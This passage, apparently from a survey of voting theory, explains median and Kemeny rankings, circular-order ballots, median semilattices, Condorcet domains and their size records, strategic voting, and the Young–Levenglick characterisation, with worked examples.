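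The opposing argument is that the three ballots are closer in total to xyz, yzx and zxy than to the three reversals. So if the ballots are noisy reports of a true ranking, they are evidence against the reversals, even though they don't favour any candidate for first place. And in the nine-voter example, anyone who thinks a candidate should win if they beat every rival by a majority has to choose b.

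The noise models partly support both sides. When votes are nearly random, the most probable winner is a Borda winner, and the cyclic part can at most break ties. When votes are accurate, the cyclic part matters a great deal. Cancelling it therefore makes sense if the aim is to pick one winner from very unreliable votes, but is harder to justify if the votes are reliable or the aim is to represent the voters' pairwise judgements.

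The disagreement between the two methods is also limited. If the top candidate of a ranking had a negative β, moving that candidate to the bottom would reduce the total distance, so the top candidate of a median ranking never has a below-average Borda score. By the same argument, the bottom candidate never has an above-average one.

### The cyclic part and computational hardness

Without a cyclic part, the median ranking is easy to find because it is the order of the Borda scores. Zwicker uses this to explain why the Kemeny rule is hard to compute when approval voting and the Borda rule are not, although all three are versions of one procedure with different ballots and outcomes. In this procedure, the *(j, k)-Kemeny rule*, each ballot sorts the candidates into j levels and the outcome sorts them into k. Zwicker proposed it as an alternative to the median procedure, and it scores only the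 pairs that the outcome puts in strict order.

The rule is easy to compute if j or k is 2. With two-level ballots, each margin is a difference between approval totals, so the cyclic part is zero. With two-level outcomes, the cyclic part may be nonzero but has no effect, because any cycle goes from the upper level to the lower exactly as often as it goes back up.

With three levels, a cycle can gain more than it loses. The cycle from the seven-voter profile does so when b is at the top, a is in the middle, and d and c are at the bottom. The steps from b to a and from a to d go down, the step from d to c stays level, and only the step from c back to b goes up, for a net gain of 3.5.

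Zwicker uses this to prove that the rule is NP-hard when the outcomes have three or more levels and the ballots are rankings or also have three or more levels. He starts from a problem known to be hard, that of dividing the points of a network into three groups so that the lines between groups have the greatest total weight. For each line between two points u and v, he adds two candidates, e and f, and a cycle from u to e to v to f and back to u. The cycle contributes nothing if u and v are on the same level, wherever e and f go, but if u and v are on different levels, placing e and f suitably gains the weight of the line once. A fast method for finding the best three-level outcome would therefore also find the best division of the network.

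For three-level outcomes, the problem remains hard even when the majorities form a ranking, so hidden cycles are enough to make it hard. But when the outcome must be a full ranking and the majorities form one, that ranking is the median, however large the hidden cycles are. Zwicker's proof therefore cannot cover the Kemeny rule, which Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had shown to be hard in 1989. For that rule, a cyclic part is necessary for the difficulty but not sufficient.

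The cyclic part can also be much more complicated than the Borda part. With m candidates, m − 1 numbers describe the Borda part and (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 describe the cyclic part. With twenty candidates, that is 19 numbers for the Borda part and 171 for the cyclic part. Zwicker conjectures, "with low confidence", that three-level outcomes become easy to find if the cyclic part consists of only one or two simple cycles.

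### Seating plans and other circular orders

A *circular order* arranges the candidates around a circle with no starting point, so ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC are the same circular order. Each circular order of m candidates corresponds to m rankings, one for each place where the circle can be cut. There are therefore m!/m = (m − 1)! circular orders, which gives 2 for three candidates, 6 for four, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten.

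In *Voting on cyclic orders, group theory, and ballots*, Crisman, Holleran and colleagues (2024) suggest several uses for ballots that are circular orders. A family might vote on the seating at a holiday dinner, or a university department might vote on the rotation of its courses. The audience of a poker tournament might vote on where the players sit, which affects their chances of winning.

With three candidates, the two meanings of a cyclic ballot lead to the same three rankings. *On the Weighted Quartet Consensus problem* (2016) proves that a ranking comes from cutting the circular order xyz exactly when it agrees with two of the three preferences x over y, y over z and z over x. The rankings that do so are those at distance 1 from the ballot containing this cycle.

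With more candidates, the two kinds of ballot differ. A circular order does not rank either candidate in a pair above the other, since each comes after the other if one goes far enough round. The smallest unit of information is a *triple* of candidates x, y and z. Going clockwise from x, one reaches either y or z first, so each triple has two possible orientations.

This suggests two distances between circular orders:

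- *Swap distance:* the smallest number of swaps of neighbours that turns one into the other.
- *Triple distance:* the number of triples that have opposite orientations.

Swapping two neighbours reverses the m − 2 triples that contain both. With four candidates, one swap can turn ABCD into any other circular order except its reversal, ADCB, which takes two swaps. The corresponding triple distances are 2 and 4, twice the swap distances, so both distances give the same medians.

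With five candidates they no longer agree. The table compares all 24 circular orders with ABCDE.

| Type of order | Example | How many | Swap distance | Triple distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same order | ABCDE | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One swap | ABCED | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| One candidate moved two places | ABECD | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Every second candidate | ACEBD | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two separate swaps | ADCEB | 5 | 2 | 6 |
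| Reversal of one swap | ADECB | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Complete reversal | AEDCB | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If a voter wants ABCDE, ADCEB is closer than ACEBD by swaps, but ACEBD is closer by triples. Neither distance is suitable if all that matters is who sits next to whom, because a reversal is then harmless but counts as the worst possible outcome under both distances.

### Medians around a circle

As with rankings, a median circular order is one with the smallest total distance to the ballots. With four candidates, its swap distance is 0 from identical ballots, 2 from reversed ballots and 1 from all the others. If n voters take part, the total distance of an order is therefore

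n − (votes for the order) + (votes for its reversal),

and the median is the order with the largest lead over its own reversal.

Suppose three voters submit ABCD, ABDC and ACBD. Their orientations of the four triples are:

| Triple | ABCD | ABDC | ACBD | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC | ABC | ACB | ABC |
| A, B, D | ABD | ABD | ABD | ABD |
| A, C, D | ACD | ADC | ACD | ACD |
| B, C, D | BCD | BDC | BDC | BDC |

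No circular order fits all four majorities. Starting from A, the first three majorities put B before C, B before D and C before D, which gives ABCD. But the fourth majority is BDC, and ABCD contains BCD instead. This is a Condorcet effect for triples. Nobody voted for the reversal of any ballot, so each ballot leads its reversal by one vote. The three ballots tie as medians, each with a total distance of two swaps.

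Cutting every ballot at the same candidate turns the circular orders into rankings, which have a median, but in this example the result depends on the cut. Cutting at A leaves the rankings BCD, BDC and CBD, whose median is BCD, so the result is ABCD. Cutting at B gives ABDC, and cutting at D gives ACBD. Cutting at C leaves DAB, ABD and BDA, which form a majority cycle, and all three tie. The choice of cut would be arbitrary, because the candidates around a table have no natural starting point.

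### Points and partial ballots

Crisman and colleagues start from points rather than a distance. In the rules they study, a ballot for one circular order gives points to every circular order, and the order with the most points wins. They require only neutrality, meaning that renaming the candidates renames the result in the same way. With four candidates, such a rule depends on three numbers: the points for the order on the ballot, for its reversal and for each of the other four orders.

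Two of their examples are nevertheless median procedures. The first gives 2 points to the order on the ballot, 0 to its reversal and 1 to every other order. The second, for five candidates, gives each order 4 points minus its swap distance from the ballot. In both, the order with the most points has the smallest total swap distance from the ballots. The authors call the second "Borda-like" and leave distances and a possible counterpart to the Kemeny rule for later work.

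They apply the first rule to four voters, of whom two vote for ACBD, one for its reversal ADBC, and one for ACDB. ACBD and ACDB tie, although ACBD has twice as many votes, because the vote for the reversal cancels one of the votes for ACBD. Another of their rules gives 2 points to the order on the ballot and 1 to its reversal, so ACBD wins alone. This rule may suit a dinner party better, since reversing the seating keeps everybody next to the same people.

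A voter may not want to describe a whole circle. The *ROLO ballot* names only one player and the neighbours that player should have on the right and on the left. There are m(m − 1)(m − 2) such ballots, which for seven players is 210, compared with 720 circular orders. The *TRAD ballot*, for four players, names two players who should sit opposite each other and two who should be neighbours in a particular direction. In the simplest scoring of each ballot, a seating plan gets one point for every wish it meets. This also fits the median idea, with the number of unmet wishes as the distance, although the ballots and the outcomes are different kinds of object.

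A circular order can win by partly meeting many voters' wishes, even when other orders match more ballots exactly. In a profile of 3,432 ROLO ballots that Crisman and colleagues construct, ACBD wins with 2,432 points, ahead of its reversal with 2,336. Only 564 ballots describe ACBD exactly, and three other orders have more, including the reversal with 772. Crisman and colleagues find such results troubling, but they point out that voting on circular orders has no accepted principles that would make this one a paradox. ACBD does meet more of the voters' wishes than any other order, as the rule requires of a winner.

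### Circular medians in biology

Much of the practical interest in combining circular orders comes from biology. Many genes are most active at a particular stage of the cell cycle, and different experiments give somewhat different orders for these peaks. In *Circular Rank Aggregation and its Application to Cell-cycle Genes Expressions*, Barragán, Rueda and Fernández combine several data sets into one circular order, using one method based on pairs and another based on triples. They call the problem new. Their data are angles, which record how far apart the peaks are as well as their order, so the problem is not quite the same as voting with circular orders.

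Some genomes are circular too, and biologists look for a median genome as a possible common ancestor of several species. *Rearrangement Problems with Duplicated Genomic Markers* (2014) reports that finding one is NP-hard for most ways of measuring the distance between genomes. One exception is a generalised breakpoint distance, which depends on which genes are neighbours. Under this distance, if the median may contain circular chromosomes, an algorithm can find it in time proportional to n log n for n genes.

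A list of pairwise preferences fits some ranking if it contains no cycle, which is easy to check. The corresponding check for circular orders can be hard. Zvi Galil and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1977 that deciding whether a list of oriented triples fits some circular order is NP-complete. Finding the circular order that agrees with the most triples is at least as hard, since it would also show whether all of them can be satisfied. Both problems are this hard when ballots may leave some triples out. If every triple has an orientation, one can cut the circle at any candidate, see whether the triples containing that candidate give a ranking of the others, and then check the remaining triples against that ranking. This quickly shows whether the majorities fit a circular order, but it does not find the median when they don't.

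## Sets of preferences where majority rule gives the median

A majority cycle arises when judgements that each have majority support cannot all hold in one admissible outcome. For some kinds of outcome, the majority judgements always combine into an admissible one. That outcome is the median, and finding it takes little more than counting votes. Monjardet and colleagues advise anyone combining non-numerical data to look first for a structure with this property.

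### From three numbers to lattices

The median of 4, 5 and 8 is 5. There is a way to compute it without sorting the numbers, using only the minimum and maximum:

max(min(4, 5), min(5, 8), min(4, 8)) = max(4, 5, 4) = 5

min(max(4, 5), max(5, 8), max(4, 8)) = min(5, 8, 8) = 5

Other objects have counterparts of the minimum and maximum. In a partially ordered set, some elements are below others (where "below" includes being equal), but two elements need not be comparable. The *meet* of two elements, p ∧ q, is the greatest element below both, and their *join*, p ∨ q, is the least element above both. A *lattice* is a partially ordered set in which every two elements have a meet and a join. Numbers form a lattice with the minimum as meet and the maximum as join. The subsets of a set also form one, with intersection as meet and union as join, so the meet of {p, q} and {q, r} is {q} and their join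 is {p, q, r}.

In a lattice, the first formula becomes the join of the three pairwise meets, and the second becomes the meet of the three pairwise joins. For subsets, both formulas give the items in at least two of the three sets, which is majority voting on each item. For {p, r}, {p, s} and {r, s, t}, they give {p, r, s}.

The two formulas disagree in some lattices. One example is the lattice of ways to divide three objects x, y and z into classes, with finer divisions below coarser ones. The divisions xy|z, xz|y and yz|x each put two objects in one class. The meet of any two of them is x|y|z, with every object alone, and the join of any two is the single class xyz. So the first formula gives x|y|z and the second gives xyz.

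The formulas agree for every three elements exactly when the lattice is *distributive*, which Monjardet notes has been known since at least 1936. Distributive means that

p ∧ (q ∨ r) = (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r)

for all p, q and r, just as multiplication distributes over addition. For the three divisions above, the left side is xy|z and the right side is x|y|z. Barbut generalised the formulas from three elements to any odd number, by taking the meet of each majority of the elements and then the join of all these meets. In a distributive lattice, he proved, the result is the unique element with the least total distance to the ones given.

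Lists of numbers also form a distributive lattice, if one list is below another whenever none of its entries is larger than the corresponding entry. When the distance between two lists is the sum of the differences between corresponding entries, the median takes the middle value of each entry separately. In an example of Monjardet's, the median of (3, 2, 7), (1, 4, 8) and (2, 5, 6) is (2, 4, 7).

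### Distance in a semilattice

Preferences often have meets but not joins. For example, the partial order that contains only "a over b" and the one that contains only "b over a" have the empty order as their meet. They have no join, because no partial order contains both judgements. A partially ordered set in which every two elements have a meet is a *meet semilattice*.

To define a distance in a semilattice, one first breaks each element into join-irreducible parts. An element is *join-irreducible* if it is not the join of other elements. Among subsets, these are the single-item sets, since {p, q} is the join of {p} and {q}. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 9, every number except 1 is join-irreducible. The smallest element does not count because, by convention, it is the join of no elements. Every element of a finite semilattice is the join of the join-irreducibles below it.

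The *symmetric difference distance* between two elements is the number of join-irreducibles that are below one but not the other. The distance between 5 and 8 is 3, because of 6, 7 and 8. The distance between {p, q} and {q, r} is 2. For relations, the join-irreducibles are the single ordered pairs, so this is the same distance as before.

The remoteness formula also holds with join-irreducibles in place of ordered pairs. A voter *supports* a join-irreducible if it is below the voter's ballot. Having a join-irreducible below the outcome lowers the remoteness by the number of voters who support it minus the number who do not. The ideal outcome would have below it every join-irreducible that a majority supports and none that only a minority supports. Such an outcome can fail to exist in two ways.

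The majority-supported elements may have no join. For example, in the case of partial orders, if three voters submit abc, bca and cab, the majority preferences form a cycle, and no partial order contains the whole cycle.

The join may also bring in elements that most voters reject. Suppose five experts classify x, y and z. One puts all three together, two choose xy|z, and two choose yz|x. Three experts put x with y and three put y with z, but only one puts x with z. The join of the two majority judgements is the single class xyz, which also puts x with z. If the distance between two classifications is the number of pairs of objects on which they differ, xyz has a total distance of 8 from the experts' classifications. Putting each object in its own class gives a smaller total, 7. The medians are xy|z and yz|x, with 6 each.

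Median classifications still have some connection with majority rule. A theorem by Monjardet and colleagues implies that a median classification puts two objects together only if a chain of pairs links them and at least half the experts put each pair in the chain together. But finding a median classification is in general as difficult as finding a median ranking.

### Median semilattices

A *median semilattice* is a meet semilattice that meets two conditions:

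- the elements below any given element form a distributive lattice;
- if every two of three elements have a join, then all three have a common join.

Classifications violate the first condition. Partial orders violate both. They violate the second because any two of the judgements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" can occur together in a partial order, but all three cannot.

Many median semilattices consist of sets of compatible items. Suppose some friends want to go to the same talks at a conference. Talks p and q are at the same time, and talks r and s do not clash with anything. Any set of talks without a clash is an admissible ballot or outcome. The second condition holds because a set of talks is admissible whenever no two talks in it clash.

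Hans-Jürgen Bandelt and Barthélemy proved in 1984 that in a median semilattice with an odd number of voters, the unique median is the join of the join-irreducibles that a majority supports. If three voters submit {p, r}, {p, s} and {q, r, s}, then p, r and s have two votes each and q has one. The median is {p, r, s}, at distances 1, 1 and 2 from the submitted sets.

The proof uses both conditions. Any two majorities share a voter, so any two majority-supported elements are below that voter's ballot and therefore have a join. By the second condition, all the majority-supported elements have a common join. In a distributive lattice, a join-irreducible below a join must be below one of the elements joined. The first condition therefore implies that every join-irreducible below the common join has majority support, so the common join is the ideal outcome.

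With an even number of voters, exactly half may support some of the join-irreducibles. The medians are then all the outcomes formed by joining the majority-supported elements with any selection of the tied ones, as long as the join exists. If a fourth friend submits {q, r}, talk r has three votes and the others have two each. The six medians are {r}, {p, r}, {q, r}, {r, s}, {p, r, s} and {q, r, s}. The sets {p, q, r} and {p, q, r, s} are not medians because p and q clash. In a distributive lattice the join always exists, so the medians form a complete interval, as they do for arbitrary relations.

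### Three axioms

In 2000, F. R. McMorris, Henry Martyn Mulder and Robert Powers proved that three axioms characterise the median procedure on a median semilattice. The axioms apply to any procedure that returns at least one outcome for every profile, whatever the number of voters.

- *Faithfulness.* With a single voter, the only outcome is that voter's ballot.
- *Consistency.* This is the reinforcement condition from the discussion of the Squared Kemeny rule: if two profiles share some outcomes, the combined profile has exactly those.
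- *Condorcet.* Suppose exactly half the voters support a join-irreducible s, and let s⁻ be the element immediately below s. For every t that has a join with s, the procedure returns t ∨ s if and only if it returns t ∨ s⁻.

Young and Levenglick also use consistency to characterise median rankings. The Condorcet axiom means that an evenly split judgement can go either way.

With a single yes-or-no question, the axioms lead to majority rule. If one voter says yes and one says no, the Condorcet axiom requires both answers to be outcomes. If a third voter says yes, faithfulness makes yes the only outcome for that voter alone. Consistency then makes yes the outcome for all three, since it is the only answer shared by the pair and the third voter. In a larger electorate, one can pair off opposing voters in the same way until only the majority's surplus is left.

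*The median procedure for n-trees* (Barthélemy and McMorris, 1986) gives an earlier version of this result for hierarchical classifications, such as the division of species into genera and families. A hierarchy is a collection of groups in which any two are nested or disjoint, and the distance between two hierarchies is the number of groups that appear in only one of them. Compatibility again depends only on pairs of groups, so with an odd number of hierarchies, the groups that appear in more than half of them form the median hierarchy.

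### Single-peaked rankings

No ranking contains all the pairs of another, so inclusion cannot be used to order rankings. In 1963 Guilbaud and Pierre Rosenstiehl instead chose a reference ranking and put P below Q if Q disagrees with the reference on every pair on which P does. All the rankings then form a lattice, but with three or more candidates it is not distributive, so the two median formulas can give different results. For example, if the reference is abc and the formulas are applied to bac, bca and acb, the first gives bac and the second gives bca.

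Some smaller sets of rankings do form distributive lattices. The best known are the *single-peaked* rankings, which the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. The candidates are arranged along a fixed line, for example from left to right in politics. Each voter has a favourite and, on either side of that favourite, prefers nearer candidates to more distant ones. Equivalently, among any three candidates, no voter ranks the middle one last.

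If the line is a, b, c, the single-peaked rankings are abc, bac, bca and cba. In this order, each is one swap from the next, so the distances between them match those between the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. If three voters submit abc, bca and cba, they are at positions 1, 3 and 4, and the median is at position 3, which is bca. Majority rule gives the same ranking, since b beats a, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. The total distance from bca to the three submitted rankings is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

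With more candidates, the single-peaked rankings no longer form a single chain, but they still form a distributive lattice. Guilbaud noticed this in 1952 and drew the lattice for five candidates, which has 16 rankings. There are 2ᵐ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings of m candidates, because last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, second-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on, which gives m − 1 choices between two candidates.

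With an odd number of single-peaked ballots, the majority relation is therefore a ranking, and it is the unique median among all rankings, including those that are not single-peaked. With an even number, there may be ties, and some medians may not be single-peaked, as happens when the only two ballots are abc and cba.

### All the domains without majority cycles

Restrictions other than single-peakedness also prevent cycles. A *Condorcet domain* is a set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle when an odd number of voters choose their ballots from it.

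Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Any two of these majorities share a voter, so at least one voter has the ranking xyz, another yzx and another zxy. A set of rankings of three candidates is therefore a Condorcet domain exactly if it leaves out at least one of abc, bca and cab and at least one of acb, bac and cba. There are nine ways to leave out one of each, and each leaves four rankings. The two missing rankings always have exactly one candidate in the same place, so leaving them out means that this candidate never takes that place. For candidate b, the possibilities are:

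| Condition | Rankings allowed | Name |
|---|---|---|
| b is never last | abc, bac, bca, cba | single-peaked |
| b is never first | abc, acb, cab, cba | single-dipped |
| b is never in the middle | acb, bac, bca, cab | group-separable |

In a *group-separable* domain, one can split any set of two or more candidates into two groups so that every voter puts one whole group above the other. Here the groups are {b} and {a, c}.

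Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that for any number of candidates, a set of rankings is a Condorcet domain if and only if every three candidates satisfy at least one of these nine conditions. Different triples can satisfy different conditions. The three rankings in the seven-voter profile (three cbad, two badc, two adcb) violate all nine conditions for a, b and c, whose orders are cba, bac and acb respectively. But a profile can violate the conditions without producing a cycle, as this one does if one adcb voter abstains.

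Arrow's theorem does not rule out majority voting on a Condorcet domain, because the rule only has to handle profiles of rankings from that domain. With an odd number of voters, majority voting satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, show that the majority ranking of an odd profile drawn from a Condorcet domain can always be added to the domain without creating cycles. They call a domain *closed* if it contains all such rankings. They draw a line between two rankings of the domain if no other ranking in it lies between them. For a closed domain, this graph is always a *median graph*, meaning that for any three points, exactly one point is on a shortest path between each pair of them. In a tree, for example, it is the point where the three paths meet. Conversely, every finite median graph comes from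 some closed Condorcet domain. If a closed domain contains a ranking and its reverse, it forms a distributive lattice.

The diagram of all six rankings of three candidates is not a median graph, because abc, bca and cab are evenly spaced around it and no single ranking lies between every pair of them. The single-peaked rankings of three candidates form a line, and the group-separable ones form a square.

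If the graph is a line, the domain is *single-crossing*, meaning that each pair of candidates changes order at most once along the line. The majority ranking is then the middle voter's ballot. Puppe and Slinko prove that the only other domains that guarantee that some voter's ballot always matches the majority ranking are certain domains of four rankings, whose graph is a square.

### How large a Condorcet domain can be

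A larger domain gives voters more rankings to choose from. In 1978 Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain has more than 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings, the number of single-peaked ones. Abello and Johnson disproved this in 1984, but Craven, unaware of their work, made the same conjecture in 1992.

Four candidates are enough for a counterexample. With the candidates in the line a, b, c, d, it consists of all rankings in which b is never first among {a, b, c} or {a, b, d}, and c is never last among {a, c, d} or {b, c, d}. There are nine such rankings: abcd, acbd, acdb, cabd, cadb, cdab, cdba, dcab and dcba. This is the smallest interesting case of Peter Fishburn's *alternating scheme*, which requires the middle candidate of each triple to be "never first" if its position in the line is even and "never last" if it is odd.

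Fishburn's domains are the largest possible for up to seven candidates. For eight candidates, they contain 222 rankings, but *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives* (2023) proves that the maximum is 224 and that only one domain reaches it, up to renaming the candidates. For more than eight candidates, the maximum is unknown. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) gives the current records.

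| Candidates | Single-peaked | Largest known domain | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 (maximum) | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 (maximum) | 120 |
| 6 | 32 | 45 (maximum) | 720 |
| 7 | 64 | 100 (maximum) | 5,040 |
| 8 | 128 | 224 (maximum) | 40,320 |
| 9 | 256 | 492 | 362,880 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,104 | 3,628,800 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 59,430 | about 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 524,288 | 3,155,366 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
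| 25 | 16,777,216 | 160,316,046 | about 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Karpov and colleagues found the domains for 9 to 20 candidates by overlapping two copies of a large domain with one candidate fewer, then searching for conditions on the triples that neither copy covers. Fishburn had shown that domains on n and m candidates combine into one on n + m − 1 candidates whose size is the product of the two. Repeatedly combining the record domain for 20 candidates in this way can multiply the size by 3,155,366 for every 19 extra candidates, or about 2.198 per candidate. Ran Raz proved in 2000 that the maximum size grows at most exponentially in the number of candidates, so the share of all rankings that a Condorcet domain can contain approaches zero as that number grows.

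However, a domain's size is a poor measure of voters' freedom. In the record domain for twelve candidates, only four can be anyone's favourite. The single-peaked domain allows every candidate to be someone's favourite. It also contains two opposite rankings, and one can get from any of its rankings to any other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring candidates without leaving the domain. According to *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* (Puppe and Slinko, 2024), it is the only domain with all three properties among the Condorcet domains that one cannot enlarge without allowing cycles.

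*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, the average distance from a randomly chosen ranking to the nearest one in the domain. The paper reports this measure for all 256,895 domains on six candidates that cannot be enlarged, counting domains that differ only in the candidates' names as one. The measure correlated only weakly with domain size (0.345). A group-separable domain with 32 rankings covered the possible rankings best, although the largest domain has 45. Its rankings are built by taking the candidates in a fixed order and placing each one above or below all those still to come. For eight candidates, some group-separable domains with 128 rankings also cover the possible rankings better than the record domain with 224.

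A domain can be very small and still impossible to enlarge. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) cites Raynaud's result that such domains with only four rankings exist for any number of candidates from four upwards.

### Weak orders under another distance

Weak orders form a median semilattice without any restriction on the ballots, but this requires a different distance. Any weak order corresponds to a nested series of *top groups*, each containing all the candidates down to some level. If a is first, b and c tie for second, and d is last, the top groups are {a}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}. A collection of groups belongs to some weak order if every two of them are nested, so compatibility depends only on pairs of groups. The distance between two weak orders is the number of top groups that appear in only one of them.

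With an odd number of voters, the top groups of the median weak order are those that appear on more than half the ballots. If the ballots are abc, bca and cba, the only top groups on at least two ballots are {b, c} and the full set. The median therefore ties b and c above a, whereas the Kemeny rule gives bca.

For the seven voters, the result is worse because the median ties all four candidates, although every voter prefers a to d. The tie occurs because no top group except the full set has a majority. The groups {c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c} from the ballot cbad have three votes each, and those from the other ballots have two. The four-way tie has a total distance of 21, compared with 24 for cbad.

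Monjardet and colleagues warn that medians under this distance often distinguish few candidates. Two voters support the same top group only if they agree exactly on its members, so voters who agree on most pairs may have no group in common. That makes the method easy to compute but unsuitable for most elections with many candidates.

### Strategic voting

A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a better result by submitting a false ballot. On a Condorcet domain with an odd number of voters, choosing the candidate who beats all the others is strategy-proof, provided that false ballots must also come from the domain. Suppose x wins and a voter prefers y. This voter already supports y against x, so no other ballot can help y beat x, and y cannot become the winner.

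Without this proviso, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. In the example with abc, bca and cba, candidate b wins. If the third voter submits cab, which is not single-peaked, instead of cba, the majorities form a cycle and abc, bca and cab tie as medians. The tie-break could then put c, this voter's favourite, first. Puppe and Slinko show that every closed Condorcet domain also allows many other strategy-proof rules.

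When the outcome is a complete order, strategy-proofness depends on how voters compare different orders. *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2022) assumes that each voter's favourite outcome is their honest ballot, and that any outcome between this favourite and a second outcome is no worse for the voter than the second. It proves that, under these assumptions, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when the result of an honest ballot always lies between that ballot and the result of any false one.

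Majority voting on join-irreducibles meets this condition. A voter who gives a false answer about one of them can only push the result on it away from their true opinion, so wherever the honest and dishonest results differ, the honest one agrees with the voter. The same argument works if each join-irreducible has its own quota, such as two thirds of the votes, as long as the elements that reach their quotas always have a join. With an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike and, when they submit at most two different outcomes, always returns one of them.

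Savaglio and Vannucci apply this to weak orders and describe majority rule on top groups as a generalised Condorcet–Kemeny rule. The name is misleading, because the distance counts top groups rather than pairs, and the two rules can disagree as much as they do for the seven voters. The assumption about voters' preferences is also demanding. Under this distance, a tie between all the candidates lies between abc and cba, so a voter whose ballot is abc must consider the tie at least as good as cba. A voter who wants a definite decision above all might prefer cba.

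## Arguments for and against the median ranking

When the majorities form a ranking, the Kemeny rule, Ranked Pairs, the Slater rule and several others all return it. These rules differ only when there is a cycle, so the case for the median ranking depends on how it resolves cycles. One argument for it starts from conditions a voting rule should meet, and another starts from probability.

### The Young–Levenglick theorem

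Kemeny's own axioms concern the distance. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, thought that this missed the point, since people have to live with the decisions and not with the distance. They put conditions on the rule itself, which may return one or more consensus rankings for each profile:

- *Neutrality.* Renaming the candidates on every ballot renames them in the result in the same way.
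- *Consistency.* This is the reinforcement condition again: if two groups share some consensus rankings, the merged group has exactly those.
- *Condorcet condition.* If a majority prefers x to y, no consensus ranking has y immediately above x. If x and y tie, then swapping them in any consensus ranking where they are neighbours gives another consensus ranking.

Young and Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only rule that meets all three.

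The Kemeny rule meets the Condorcet condition because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only one comparison. It is consistent because a ranking's remoteness from a merged group is the sum of its remoteness from each of the two original groups. If a ranking has the lowest remoteness from both groups, it also has the lowest sum, and any other ranking with that sum must also have the lowest remoteness from both.

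This argument doesn't depend on the disagreement distance. Monjardet and colleagues note that every median procedure is consistent, whatever its distance, and the argument still holds if the distances are squared. The Condorcet condition is therefore mainly what singles out the Kemeny rule. Lederer and colleagues note that the Kemeny rule also meets the neutrality, reinforcement and continuity conditions in their theorem about the Squared Kemeny rule. The choice between the two rules depends on whether one prefers the Condorcet condition or proportionality.

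The proof that no other rule meets the conditions begins by showing that the consensus rankings depend only on the margins. Suppose two groups of voters have the same margins, and a third group submits the reverse of every ballot in the first. Combining the third group with either of the others makes every margin zero. The Condorcet condition then allows any two neighbours in a consensus ranking to swap, so every ranking is a consensus ranking. By consistency, adding voters whose margins are all zero doesn't change an electorate's result. The result for all three groups combined is therefore the second group's, because the first and third cancel, and also the first group's, because the second and third cancel. So the first two groups have the same consensus rankings.

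With three candidates, one can then build any profile from simple parts. Condorcet's cyclic profile of sixty voters has margins of 24 for B over C, 10 for C over A and 6 for A over B. The following groups, merged, have the same margins:

| Group | Consensus rankings |
|---|---|
| A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6 | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| B beats C by 18, and the other pairs tie | ABC, BAC, BCA |
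| C beats A by 4, and the other pairs tie | BCA, CAB, CBA |

The three conditions determine the rankings in each row. In the cycle, the Condorcet condition rules out ACB, BAC and CBA because each puts a candidate immediately above one that beat it, and neutrality makes the remaining three tie. In the second row, A ties with everyone and can go anywhere, but C must be below B. The third row works in the same way. Only BCA appears in all three rows, so by consistency it is the only consensus ranking, and it is also the median ranking. The same construction works for any margins on three candidates.

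For four or more candidates, the proof is geometric. Each set of margins is a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of candidates. Consistency implies that the points at which a given ranking wins form a convex region, so a flat boundary separates the regions of any two rankings. Young and Levenglick use the three-candidate case to find the direction of these boundaries and show that they are the same as the Kemeny rule's.

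A much weaker Condorcet condition still leaves only three rules: the Kemeny rule, the rule that reverses its rankings, and the rule that always declares all rankings tied. The weaker condition requires only that a candidate who ties with every other candidate can go anywhere in the ranking.

### Agreement on a winner

Consistency applies to whole rankings. It does not guarantee that a candidate who wins in each of two districts also wins when the districts merge. Suppose the ballots are:

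- first district: three abc, two bca
- second district: four acb, three cba, three bac

In the first district, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, and the median ranking is abc. In the second, the majorities form a cycle, with a beating c and c beating b by 7 to 3, and b beating a by 6 to 4. The median ranking is acb, which goes against only the narrowest of these majorities. So a wins both districts. But in the merged electorate, b beats both a and c by 8 to 7, and the median ranking is bac. The consistency condition does not apply because the districts order b and c differently and so have no consensus ranking in common.

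Every rule that always elects a candidate who beats all the others is inconsistent for winners. Young and Levenglick prove this in general, and *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that five voters are enough if the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Suppose three voters submit abc, bca and cab. By symmetry, all three candidates tie for first place. Two more voters submit acb and cab. Swapping the names a and c leaves this pair of ballots unchanged, so c cannot be their only winner. If the rule were consistent for winners, adding the first group would not change the result of the second. But among all five voters, c beats both a and b by 3 to 2, so c must win alone.

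Only rules that give points for positions are consistent for winners, but all of them can reject a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival. Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994) reproduces an example from Condorcet with 81 voters and three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter comes first on 31 ballots, second on 39 and last on 11. Paul comes first on 39, second on 31 and last on 11. Any rule that gives more points for first place than for second puts Paul ahead of Peter, although 41 of the 81 voters prefer Peter to Paul and 60 prefer Peter to Jack.

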